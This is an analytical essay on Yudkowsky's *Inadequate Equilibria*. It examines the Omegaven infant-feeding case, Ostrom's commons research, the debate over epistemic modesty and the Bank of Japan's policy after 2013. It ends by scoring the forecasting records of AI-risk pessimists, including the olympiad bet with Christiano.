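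The 37% may be a little high. According to the paper, 36 of the 49 infants on soybean oil survived without a transplant while they were on the feed, so 13, or 27%, died or received a transplant. The other five events happened later or to infants already in that count. The gap is still large, and other results also favor fish oil. Among the infants who survived without a transplant, cholestasis cleared up during feeding in 19 of 38 on fish oil but only 2 of 36 on soybean oil.

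But the researchers did not assign infants to the two oils at random. The abstract calls the soybean group contemporary, while the paper's discussion calls it historical. If the two groups differed in how ill they were or how well their hospitals looked after them, some of the gap would have appeared even if both had received the same oil. The infants on fish oil may also have done better partly because they got less fat. Doctors usually give fish oil at about 1 gram per kilogram of body weight a day and have often given soybean oil at two or three times that dose.

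Later evidence is mixed. Costa, Iannotta and colleagues (2018), in *Fish oil-based lipid emulsion in the treatment of parenteral nutrition-associated cholestasis*, compared 26 very premature infants who switched to fish oil with 30 earlier infants who stayed on soybean oil. Cholestasis took an average of 45 days to clear with fish oil and 43 days with soybean oil. The study was small, lacked random assignment, and covered premature infants in general, so it does not overturn the earlier difference in deaths. *Exclusive Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion Rescue Strategy Improves Cholestasis in Neonates*, a pilot study, reports that newborns improved when doctors switched them from a feed containing some fish oil to one with fish oil as its only fat.

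Soybean oil is not the only suspected cause. *The Use of Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion*, a 2012 review, lists premature birth and infections from the feeding line among the risk factors. According to the review, it was unresolved how fat emulsions contribute to the disease. In *Fish oil-based lipid emulsion*, Bharadwaj, Gohel and colleagues (2015) still found no consensus on how to manage the disease.

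The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, approved Omegaven on 27 July 2018 as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already had cholestasis. According to AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018), the agency relied partly on data showing that the children grew normally. It said that the two studies it reviewed were not designed to show that Omegaven was better than soybean oil, or even as good. The FDA label still excludes using Omegaven to prevent cholestasis. Fresenius Kabi (2022) later won approval for a feed that mixes four oils, for use in children of all ages.

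This history raises several problems for Yudkowsky's account. He wrote that in 2012 only Boston Children's Hospital could supply the better feed. But according to Texas Children's (2018), Texas Children's had also been giving Omegaven to babies for over a decade by the time of the approval, under compassionate use rules for unapproved drugs. Doctors elsewhere could also apply, and FDA (2018) guidance from the month before the approval explains how to obtain the product from its manufacturer.

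He also advised altruists against paying for a large study of Omegaven, arguing that too much else was broken for a study alone to fix the problem. Less than nine months after he published that advice, the FDA approved the product based on two studies, each from a single hospital, even though journals, universities and elections were working much as before.

*Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* argues that since the babies were still getting soybean oil, nobody on Earth with the necessary understanding, concern and drive could think that saving them was the most important thing to do. This doesn't follow, because a problem can persist while people are working to solve it. Specialists at three hospitals, in Houston, Boston and Los Angeles, had been trying for more than ten years to get Omegaven approved.

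The first of his three causes explains more of the delay than the other two. According to a footnote in the book, about a thousand American infants are born with short bowel syndrome each year, and two-thirds of them develop the liver disease. A company had little to gain from paying for an approval that would bring it fewer than 700 patients a year, even though the approval would have helped those patients a great deal.

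Many infants may still have died because of the delay. If the whole gap between 27% and 9% was due to the oil, and if it applied to some 670 infants a year, fish oil would have prevented about 120 deaths or transplants annually. Even a one-in-four chance of that benefit would mean about 30 prevented a year in expectation, more than enough to justify a prompt randomized trial of equal doses of the two oils. The best-supported complaint is that nobody settled the question quickly after 2009, which is a weaker charge than the one in Yudkowsky's dialogue, that babies were knowingly fed poison.

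### Communities that manage shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying groups in the fish farmers' position. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described communities that had looked after pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without selling them or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule tied each family's use of the pasture to the hay it could grow, and neighbours could check compliance by counting cows.

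Fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, used to fight over the best spots. They drew up a list of sites and assigned them by lot each September. Every boat moved to the next site each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. A fisher who found someone else in his spot had a strong reason to object. Monitoring took almost no effort, because the people harmed by cheating were there to see it.

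Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that users could change, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. Small penalties avoid the problem with the fish farmers' threat because people can impose them without ruining themselves. Her work is evidence against concluding from the payoffs alone that a group is bound to fail.

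She also documented failures, including other Turkish fisheries where newcomers kept arriving and the fishers never agreed on rules. The successes mostly involved people who lived near each other, expected to stay, and could see what the others were doing. The parents of sick infants were scattered across a continent and needed the feed for months rather than generations, so they were poorly placed to build the kind of institution she studied.

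### Failures that people repaired

Yudkowsky's standard example of medical failure used to be central-line infections. He replaced it with the case of the infants after learning that infections had fallen 43% with the precautions only partly adopted. The infants' situation then improved a great deal within a year of the book's publication.

The two repairs reveal a flaw in arguing from lists of unsolved problems, though they do not show that institutions work well. Imagine a society that discovers 100 serious problems a year and solves each one after ten years. At any moment it has about 1,000 known, unsolved problems, so a critic can always find examples. To judge how well the society is doing, you would need to measure how long each solution took and how much harm the problem did in the meantime.

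In a note in the book, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that the Affordable Care Act linked federal hospital payments to reducing these infections. Yudkowsky thinks this probably helped bring them down, which fits his first cause well, since managers now had a financial reason to act. But an earlier payment rule seems to have made little difference. In 2008 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain infections that patients caught there. Grace Lee and colleagues, in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (2012), found that infections were already falling and continued to fall at about the same rate. The sums may have been too small to matter, or doctors and nurses may already have been improving their practice for professional reasons.

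Geneticists fixed a problem that looks almost impossible to fix on Yudkowsky's account of journals. He argues that a journal cannot demand better statistics on its own, because researchers would take their striking results elsewhere. For years geneticists published links between single genes and diseases such as schizophrenia, and most of the links vanished when others tested them in larger samples. A reader of Yudkowsky's book pointed out that the field then adopted a far stricter standard. If you test a million genetic variants at the usual threshold of 5%, about 50,000 will pass by luck alone. Geneticists now divide the 5% by a million and require a p-value below 0.00000005, and results that pass this test in very large samples replicate reliably. Cheaper genotyping surely helped by making such samples possible, but researchers, journals and funders also changed their habits together.

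### Could the theory be wrong?

Yudkowsky lists three broad causes and a dozen or so mechanisms under them, which is probably enough to explain any failure after it has happened. His dialogue moves from soybean oil to the state of civilization, invoking medical licensing, voting rules, venture capital, the tax code and much else. He admits at the start that he will "play fast and loose" with his categories to make everything fit.

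Suppose there are ten possible defects, and each occurs independently in 30% of fields that work well. The chance that a healthy field has none of them is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so a critic who looks for defects will find at least one in about 97% of healthy fields. Finding one is therefore almost no evidence that a field is failing, even if every failing field has one too. In the first of the two chapters, a visitor from a better-run world asks how anything gets done on Earth and gets no answer. Yet societies with the same journals, regulators and elections produced vaccines and safer aircraft.

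Yudkowsky warned that "sloppy cynicism will usually be wrong" and that there is only so much failure to explain, so each proposed cause has to compete with the others. This is good advice, but he does not always follow it. In the infants' case, a small market and an expensive approval process account for most of the delay, yet he also lists the journals, the voters and the investors as causes.

*Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* predicts that countries with proportional representation will discuss unusual ideas earlier, both good and bad ones. Researchers could check this, but it concerns only voting systems. A broader test of Yudkowsky's three causes would start from medical treatments that later trials proved to work. People who did not know how quickly each treatment had spread would rate it on whether the doctors and managers in charge stood to gain from it, could verify its benefit, and could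 adopt it without waiting for others. If the treatments with good ratings spread no faster than the rest, the three causes would not explain much.

Claims about bad equilibria can be checked more directly. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in 1967, and no driver has had a reason to go back. If a group moves together to a supposedly better arrangement and then drifts back once the organisers stop pushing, the old arrangement was not the kind of trap that Yudkowsky describes. Evidence that people who switched on their own usually did well would also count against him, because then nothing would have been stopping the others.

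## When an outsider may trust their own judgement over experts

Suppose you think a central bank is making an expensive mistake. You know that its governors gain little from good policy and that nobody outside can overrule them. You still have to decide whether they are wrong this time, given that they disagree with you and have more data and training.

The debate over epistemic modesty is about how much you should change your mind when experts disagree with you. A cheap experiment like Yudkowsky's light bulbs can be worth trying whatever the answer, but the answer does affect whether he should have been confident, as he said he was, that the Bank of Japan was wrong.

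### The case for modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), by Gregory Lewis, makes the fullest case for modesty. Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, argues that on almost any question your confidence should follow the balance of opinion among your epistemic peers and superiors. A peer is someone as likely as you to get the answer right, and a superior is someone more likely to. Lewis would give your own opinion no more weight than any one peer's.

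Lewis imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have shared all their evidence about one tree, but Adam still gives an 80% chance that it is an oak and Beatrice gives 40%. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 60%. If they disagreed about ten thousand trees, splitting the difference would give the onlooker a lower average error than favouring one of them. Adam and Beatrice know that they are equally reliable, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too.

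Adam already took the shape of the leaves into account when he arrived at 80%. If he moves to 60% and then goes back up because the shape still looks convincing to him, he counts it twice.

Averaging helps more when there are more peers. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of peers. The average of ten guesses then has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth.

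Experts' errors are rarely independent, because many experts learned from the same teachers and textbooks. If a shared source of error accounts for a quarter of the variance in their errors, averaging their estimates can never cut the typical error by more than half, however many experts you ask. This limits how far you should trust a consensus, but it helps an outsider only if they don't share the error, and an amateur who learned economics from the same textbooks probably does.

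Modesty can make opinions less independent. Suppose Beatrice thinks 40% and her peer thinks 80%, so she takes Lewis's advice and starts saying 60%. A third peer, Charlie, thinks 40% and averages his view with the 80% and 60% he hears from the others. He gets 60%, but he would have got 53% if Beatrice had told him her original estimate. Lewis therefore recommends keeping track of both what the evidence suggests to you and what you believe after allowing for other people's opinions. The first is usually more useful to share.

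In most disagreements between an outsider and an expert, the expert is the better judge. Lewis compares the amateur to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, reading the sundial adds almost nothing. For example, a student in an introductory economics class may be convinced by the argument that a minimum wage makes employers dismiss workers whose labour is worth less than that wage. Every economist knows this argument, yet in a poll Lewis cites, 38 leading economists were fairly evenly divided on whether a higher minimum wage would reduce low-skilled employment. The economists probably know something the student does not.

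Lewis argues that outsiders who call experts biased, as they often do, must also explain how their own judgement is better. If economists forecast poorly, amateurs usually do no better. If politics affects economists' judgement, it probably affects amateurs' too, and the economists still know more economics. Even biased research can be informative, because a drug company that wants flattering results can get them more easily when its drug works.

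Lewis accepts that mavericks are sometimes right. He finds that people with a reputation for being right against the consensus beat chance but are still wrong more often than not. He compares them to venture capitalists, who make most of their money from a few big successes. But he doesn't list their predictions, so readers can't check this impression.

### Majorities and the agreement theorem

Hal Finney's majoritarianism, his rule of starting from the majority view, is simpler than Lewis's position because Finney doesn't have to decide who the experts are. But it also seems to commit him to believing in God, because most people do. Someone who defended a similar rule replied "Just no" when Yudkowsky raised this objection.

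Lewis gives more weight to experts and discounts beliefs that people did not form independently, which lowers his credence in God to 10%. But the answer can depend on which experts one chooses. Most philosophers are atheists, while most philosophers of religion are theists. In the early 1940s, an explosives expert would probably have said it was impossible to build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, and a physicist on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. To decide whether the question belonged to chemistry or physics, an outsider had to understand part of the answer. Lewis admits that in such cases modesty starts to resemble the direct reasoning it was supposed to replace.

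The economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem in 1976 that seems to support modesty. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and correctly update them on whatever evidence each sees. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, then the two numbers must be equal.

The theorem does not require them to average their opinions, as an example of Finney's that Lewis repeats shows. Two coins land heads. You see only the first and a friend sees only the second, so each of you says there is a 50% chance that both are heads. If your friend had seen tails, she would have said 0%, so you can now conclude that both coins are heads. She can conclude the same from your answer. You both move to 100%, although your opinions averaged 50%.

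Similarly, if two people start at 50% and separate pieces of ordinary evidence move each of them to 70%, the combined evidence supports about 84%. Averaging estimates suits people like Adam and Beatrice, who interpret the same evidence differently, but people with different evidence do better to share it.

Real people also start from different assumptions and make mistakes, so a disagreement does not show who should change their mind. Yudkowsky argues that ideal reasoners agree because each reasons well, and that people cannot become better reasoners by imitating the agreement. He does defer to some individuals. He once spent two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, although Anna Salamon had advised finding volunteers and improvising a class. The script failed. He had understood her reasons and still trusted his own judgement, so he concluded that he was no better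 than she was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly. After that, he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his arguments.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Lewis's onlooker splits the difference because he has no reason to trust one person more than the other. If he learns that Adam sells timber and gets a higher price when he can call a tree an oak, he should lean towards Beatrice, even though he still knows nothing about trees. Yudkowsky's main reply to modesty is that we often know what incentives people in institutions have. If we can work out beforehand where people have reason to get things right, we can defer to share prices and still doubt a central bank.

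He also thinks outsiders rarely need to match the experts. In *Living in an Inadequate World* he compares choosing between experts to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it yourself. That is true as long as you can see how the runners did in earlier races. In a field where experts seldom make clear predictions, a beginner has little track record to go on and may choose an expert for superficial reasons.

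He also doesn't claim that outsiders are usually right when they disagree with experts. In the same chapter he recalls panicking that his girlfriend was having a stroke when she had a headache and saw lopsided blobs of colour. It was her first migraine, and he thinks the unworried nurses knew it. Another time, a dermatologist diagnosed his dandruff as eczema and prescribed a steroid cream that did not cure it. Eight years later he read online that a fungus often causes dandruff, ordered a stronger antifungal shampoo from Thailand, and largely got rid of the problem. He concluded that he should trust neither his doctor nor himself on important questions without checking.

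In a later chapter he tries to show that modesty leads to absurdity. Suppose people are dreaming in a third of the moments when they believe they are awake. If you may consider only your belief that you are awake, you have to give a 33% chance to being asleep now. But you have much more evidence than that, and he sees no reason to ignore it just because a dreamer could also claim to have it. In the same way, he thinks someone who has studied common errors of reasoning should not have to rate themselves as average just because cranks also think highly of their own methods.

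Lewis can accept most of this. He would count the evidence that you are awake, because an onlooker can see it too, and he could also count a good record of predictions. The two sides disagree about evidence that convinces you but not equally capable people. Lewis thinks you should then doubt your own reading of the evidence as much as theirs, whereas Yudkowsky thinks you may keep trusting yours until someone gives you a specific reason to stop.

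### Modesty as a response to social status

Yudkowsky suspects that many people are modest for emotional reasons. One is what he calls anxious underconfidence, a fear of failure out of proportion to the consequences of failing. He mentions someone who liked physics but chose nursing because it was sure to work out. The other is status regulation, the urge to put down people who attempt more than their current standing seems to permit. On this account, when an amateur proposes a treatment for depression, the presumption upsets people, whatever the treatment's merits.

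As evidence, he says he often hears people accuse others of overconfidence for trying to do much better than normal, but hardly ever hears them accuse anyone of underconfidence for attempting too little, though both are equally mistakes. He also describes Europeans working on catastrophic risks who asked why MIRI expected to do better than universities. He explained that individual donors supported the institute, so its researchers did not have to compete for journal publications, but his listeners seemed to hear a claim that MIRI's people were superior.

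His explanation to them was a reasonable but partial answer to Lewis's question, "How are you better?" An institute that relies on donors who share its outlook avoids the pressure to publish, but it also has a reason to please those donors.

A reader of that chapter thought most people had the opposite problem, overconfidence. Employers and investors reward those who sound sure, so even people who believe in modesty have trouble practising it. If half of a group are 90% confident that a claim is true and the other half are 90% confident that it is false, only half are right, so the group as a whole is badly overconfident. Both observations could be accurate, since the people who asked Yudkowsky for career advice may have been more timid than people who argue on the internet.

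Neither observation shows whether modest people form more accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky acknowledges this. He writes that he criticised the reasoning before discussing the motives because a bad motive does not make a conclusion false. In his *Book Review*, Alexander adds that the status theory explains too much. If John has never taken a mathematics class and says he has solved P versus NP, an open problem in computer science, people doubt him because such claims are almost always false. Alexander thinks people who are too modest may simply be applying a good rule to the wrong cases.

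### Positions in between

Alexander calls the rule the outside view, which means judging your chances by how people in your situation usually do, even when your own reasons seem compelling. His father used to go to sales presentations for time-shares (part-ownership of a holiday home) and leave each one convinced he should buy. The family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and he eventually decided not to trust his impression. Yudkowsky had written that he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people accomplish great things. Alexander considers this the wrong test, because modesty mainly keeps people from making serious mistakes.

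Alexander also thinks the outside view can go badly wrong. About half of Americans believe in creation, so someone could argue that whichever side you take on evolution, you belong to a group in which half the people are wrong. If you reply that your side includes the best biologists, a creationist would reply that theirs includes the most pious preachers, and a determined sceptic could treat the two replies as equivalent. Alexander thinks it is sometimes right to reject such an argument outright, but the three patients who each believed they were Christ would have done better to take it seriously. He complains that Yudkowsky's book doesn't explain how to tell these cases apart.

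In his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Scott Aaronson agrees that an outsider will usually fail when competing against many others for money or fame, but may succeed where insiders know the answer and cannot act on it. Outsiders can also get credit in his own field, theoretical computer science, by solving one of its many precisely stated problems, because other people can check the proof. Claims about monetary policy cannot be checked this way, so an outsider making them has to ask for more trust.

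In *Epistemic modesty* (2017), Richard Ngo accepts the symmetry argument but finds a problem with it. He imagines you meeting an equal who assigns a 20% probability to a claim you consider 80% likely. If you have no time to discuss it, you should both move to 50%. But if one person can move you that far, billions of people who disagree should overwhelm your view completely, and no rational person could ever defy a consensus.

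He traces the trouble to trying to turn humility into a formal rule. Your way of reasoning might be flawed, so you become a little less confident. The reasoning behind that correction might be flawed too, so you correct again. If each correction moves you a tenth of the remaining distance towards 50%, a belief of 80% drops to 77%, then to about 74%, and keeps approaching 50%. If each correction is half as strong as the previous one, the belief settles at about 74%.

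Ngo doubts that the corrections can be this limited, because meeting a confident equal would still have to bring you down to 50%. But that meeting would give you new evidence, which a tenth round of self-doubt would not, so you can stop after one or two rounds and still change your mind when an equal disagrees. Ngo leaves the problem unsolved. He hopes for a system of reasoning that could assign a sensible small probability to its own failure, but notes that Gödel's work on what formal systems can prove about themselves may be a bad sign.

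These writers agree more than the debate suggests. One reader of *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's conclusion, agreed that people should judge experts case by case but thought this fairly obvious. The reader had never encountered the extreme modesty that Yudkowsky attacks. Lewis defends a strong version of modesty, but even he allows for cases where the experts have not looked at a question.

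### How much evidence bad incentives provide

Suppose that when an outsider disagrees with an institution, the institution is right nine times in ten, so the odds in its favour are 9 to 1. You then discover that its leaders have bad incentives. How much this should change your mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding such incentives if the institution is wrong, divided by the chance of finding them if it is right. The ratio would have to be 9 to make the odds even.

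The table assumes that you would find bad incentives in 90% of the cases where the institution is wrong.

| Chance of finding bad incentives if the institution is right | Likelihood ratio | Resulting chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |

The bottom row is unrealistic because bad incentives are so common. The Bank of Japan's governors received no bonus when the economy grew, but central bankers with sound policies don't usually receive one either. The missing bonus therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 among central banks, and is almost no evidence that the Bank was wrong.

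Incentives are better evidence against expert judgement when they predict a particular mistake. Alexander's *Book Review* illustrates this with invented scores for a central banker. Keeping money tight scores 10 points if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses, because the banker at least did the respectable thing. Loosening it by creating a lot of money scores 10 for a boom and −10 for a collapse. If tight money gives a 40% chance of a boom, the banker averages 4 points. Loose money matches that only if it gives at least a 70% chance of a boom. A banker scored this way would keep money tight even if loosening it would raise the chance of a boom from 40% to 65%.

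Critics who call such a bank too tight therefore deserve more attention than critics who call it too loose, since a bank that loosened policy despite these incentives probably had good reasons. But a bank will also keep money tight when that is the right policy, so even a likelihood ratio of 3 may be too high.

An outsider can look for the rest of the evidence in other sources, such as the dissenting economists' record of predictions. If that record supplies another factor of 3, independent of the first, the two multiply to 9. Yudkowsky relied partly on such a record when he chose whom to believe about Japan.

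Records like this take a long time to become informative. Suppose a good economist gets 70% of yes-or-no predictions right and a mediocre one gets 50%. The good economist is only about 2.3 times as likely as the mediocre one to get exactly seven out of ten right. At the same success rate, it takes about 27 predictions for that ratio to reach 9. A reader who follows many bloggers also has to allow for luck. Among twenty mediocre forecasters, the chance that at least one gets eight or more out of ten right is about two in three, and the reader is likely to remember that one.

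Lewis suggests a cheaper check for anyone who thinks the experts have overlooked an argument. The outsider and a sceptic agree on an expert to read the argument for a fee. The sceptic pays if the expert moves substantially towards the outsider's view, and otherwise the outsider pays. The expert should not work for the institution, because an insider may have the incentives in dispute.

The starting figure of nine in ten matters just as much. The odds against a lone amateur attacking a settled consensus may be far worse than 9 to 1. If half of the relevant experts already agree with the amateur, the odds are about even before considering incentives, and a likelihood ratio of 3 is enough to raise the amateur's chance of being right to 75%.

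### The Bank of Japan after 2013

Yudkowsky presented the Bank of Japan as a rare case where a government tried the policy an outsider had favoured and everyone could see the result. In 2013 the Bank set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real GDP (RGDP), its output adjusted for price changes, immediately grew by 2.3%, "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP". He concluded that a lack of money had been holding the economy 2.3% below its capacity.

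The theory behind this is respectable. When total spending falls, employers seldom cut wages, so they cut jobs. If the central bank creates enough money to restore spending, employers can hire again and output recovers. The gain is temporary, because wages eventually adjust anyway.

Both friendly reviewers accepted the story. Aaronson mentioned it as fact, and Alexander wrote that the Japanese economy "instantly improved". More than five years later, Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, compared the claim with official data. He found that real GDP had not been declining before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, with no clear change in the trend afterwards.

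The missing decline matters because growth of 2.3% would be a dramatic turnaround if output had been shrinking by 1% a year, whereas 2% would be a fairly ordinary good year if output had already been growing by 1%. The difference between 2.3% and 2.0% is not important, since statisticians revise such figures.

Barnett also looked at the article that Yudkowsky cited as an update. It gave no real GDP figures and was mainly about employment, where he thought the effect looked weak. Inflation stayed below the Bank's 2% target, with no substantial sustained rise until 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, but he attributed that to a sales tax increase.

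Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog had helped persuade Yudkowsky, replied that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Sumner thought the new policy had raised output for a time. Share prices had reacted as if investors expected more growth, and unemployment had fallen well below its level in the boom of 2006. Growth had also held up better after the 2014 tax increase than after an earlier one. Since Japan's working-age population was growing much more slowly than before, steady output growth could be a sign that the policy was helping. But Sumner thought "trillions of dollars" was too high, partly because money does not affect output in the long run.

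Barnett largely agreed. He thought it plausible that the policy had modestly raised output for several years, but he did not think the book gave that impression.

Other readers defended Yudkowsky by saying that his forecast had never been tested. He had predicted what would happen if the Bank created enough money, and low inflation suggests that it did not. This defence is consistent with how Sumner judges monetary policy. In a comment at Econlib (2017), he warned against looking at a central bank's actions in isolation and pointed to the growth of nominal GDP, which is total spending unadjusted for inflation. By that measure, a central bank's policy can be too tight even if it buys huge quantities of bonds. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post said that nominal GDP grew by only about 2% a year from 2013 to 2017 and real GDP by about 1%. They also thought that if the old policy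 had been a multi-trillion-dollar mistake, even an incomplete correction should have had a large visible effect.

The size of the claim makes this a fair objection. Japan's economy produces roughly $5 trillion a year, so it could have lost more than $2 trillion if output had stayed 3% below capacity for fifteen years. Closing that gap over four years would have added less than one percentage point a year to normal growth. A partial correction would have added even less, and the usual ups and downs could easily have hidden it. The data therefore neither confirm nor rule out a costly mistake, but Yudkowsky had presented the episode as confirmation. To test the claim properly, he would have had to state in advance how much faster nominal GDP had to grow and how much real output should rise as a result.

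The episode also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that picking the right expert is fairly easy. He may well have chosen a good economist and then misjudged what the economist's theory predicted. Sumner's proposals were about the growth of total spending, but Yudkowsky offered a rise in real output as the proof, and he got the earlier trend wrong. An outsider has to understand an expert's theory well enough to know what would show it to be right, and that takes some expertise in the subject.

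Even if the Bank did make a costly mistake, Yudkowsky was far from alone in thinking so. *Living in an Inadequate World* says he "sided with a particular band of contrarian expert economists". Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US central bank, had written about the Bank's errors, Nobel laureates had criticised its policy, and earlier Japanese governments had hinted that the Bank should create more money. Yudkowsky learned of some of this support only when he was writing the chapter. He was choosing between groups of economists, and the group he chose included some of the most prominent in the profession.

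Lewis's rule is that when experts disagree, you should have little confidence in any answer. Here that means something like even odds, so modesty did not require Yudkowsky to trust the Bank. Bad incentives and Sumner's record might have justified 70% or 80% confidence that the Bank was wrong. To go much higher, Yudkowsky had to rely on his own reading of the economic arguments, and the case gives little evidence about how reliable that reading was.

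Sumner was less sure of his own view than his reader was. Lewis quotes him as saying that economists like him should keep arguing for the views they find most convincing, because the profession learns from it. But if someone made him dictator, he would adopt the consensus policy, since from the outside he could see "no objective reason to favor my view over Krugman's".

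## How the pessimists' forecasts have fared

Yudkowsky did not say beforehand how fast Japan's output would have to grow to prove him right, so readers could still argue about the result years later. He and other pessimists have also made predictions with dates or probabilities, which are easier to score. Most of these are about how fast technology will advance, but only forecasts about how institutions behave test whether a society is inadequate.

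### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky's record

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and some readers seemed to believe it mainly because he did. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel responded by reviewing Yudkowsky's old predictions. Garfinkel put the risk of such a catastrophe this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimates more than to those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

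He found two fairly clear misses. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected people to destroy themselves with it unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though the 2001 text called this only a guess that depended on funding.

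Garfinkel's third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought a small team with little computing power would most likely find some deep insights and write a program that could improve itself, which would quickly transform the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on the amount of knowledge a system contains. Garfinkel thinks AI has since developed more as Hanson expected, because the best systems needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and Garfinkel calls that project a dead end. Yudkowsky believes he came out of the debate better than Hanson did.

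The other three examples are harder to score. Garfinkel thinks that Yudkowsky overrated his early arguments for AI risk, relied too much on a theorem about rational choice, and never publicly took account of his misses. The first two count as errors only if you agree with Garfinkel about how good the arguments were. After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he might drop the example about the theorem.

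He also called all six examples cherry-picked and expected a full survey to give a better impression. In a later comment under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history and had come away with a poor opinion of Yudkowsky's record. He then used the examples that came to mind first. He conceded that he had done little to support his conclusion about deference.

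Yudkowsky admits another miss, besides his endorsement of Gary Taubes, in the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*. The friend who questioned him about the Bank of Japan had won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than he expected. Garfinkel sees a bias towards dramatic predictions, but Yudkowsky lost this bet by predicting too little progress.

### Whether a mixed record should count against him

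One commenter on the review replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that thinkers with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought his views were still an unusually good guide to which ideas deserve attention, so readers could take the ideas seriously while discounting his probabilities.

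Another commenter objected that people who allocate money need the probabilities too. Suppose a foundation is considering a grant to prevent a pandemic that could kill everyone. The grant matters only if AI does not kill everyone anyway. A 50% chance of an AI catastrophe halves the grant's value, a 95% chance cuts it to a twentieth, and a 99.99% chance, a figure the commenter had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, cuts it to a ten-thousandth. A foundation that believed the last figure would stop funding pandemic prevention, while one that thought Yudkowsky was roughly right but overconfident might fund both pandemic prevention and AI safety.

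The first commenter also pointed out that this kind of review favours people who adjust their views toward other people's before stating them. In Lewis's terms, they report what they believe after taking everyone else's opinions into account, while Yudkowsky may be reporting only how the evidence looks to him. Someone who always announces the average of ten experts' forecasts will usually score well without contributing an idea. This is a reason to excuse some of Yudkowsky's bad scores, but also for readers not to adopt his estimate as their own.

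Other defenders compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people of that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then start an organisation to deal with it. He also thought the old forecast was similar enough to the current one to be relevant.

### Thorstad on extraordinary claims

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Epistemics* that effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, often make extraordinary claims without extraordinary evidence. A few suggestive considerations are not enough to make an improbable claim likely. If a claim starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, evidence that is 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises that chance only to about 2%.

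His two cases are the Bank of Japan and Hanson's view that some UFO sightings deserve serious consideration as real devices belonging to secret groups, on Earth or beyond it. Hanson starts from more than 100,000 reported sightings since 1940 and guesses that at least a thousand are both dramatic and hard to explain. Thorstad complains that Hanson barely argues against the usual explanation, that the observers were mistaken. Mistakes could also account for Hanson's numbers, since a thousand is 1% of 100,000, and the strangest 1% of that many honest mistakes would be very strange.

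Two cases picked to illustrate a principle can't show how often the community goes wrong. Hanson was also Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate about AI, so his opinion of UFOs is weak evidence about the pessimists. Thorstad asks for the same standard of evidence for claims that humanity faces very high risks. Pessimists could reply that it would be more extraordinary if people stayed safe while building machines far more capable than themselves. His principle can't settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about how likely the claim was before anyone looked at the evidence.

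### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, tried to find a prediction they disagreed about that would be settled soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal under contest conditions at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and according to a comment under the post, Christiano confirmed the result.

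Christiano had proposed a way to score the two forecasts. Yudkowsky had given the actual outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so he would earn one "bit" of credit, meaning that an observer who had trusted both men equally would now give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight as Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of only about 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano later softened this rule, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. One commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead of 2.

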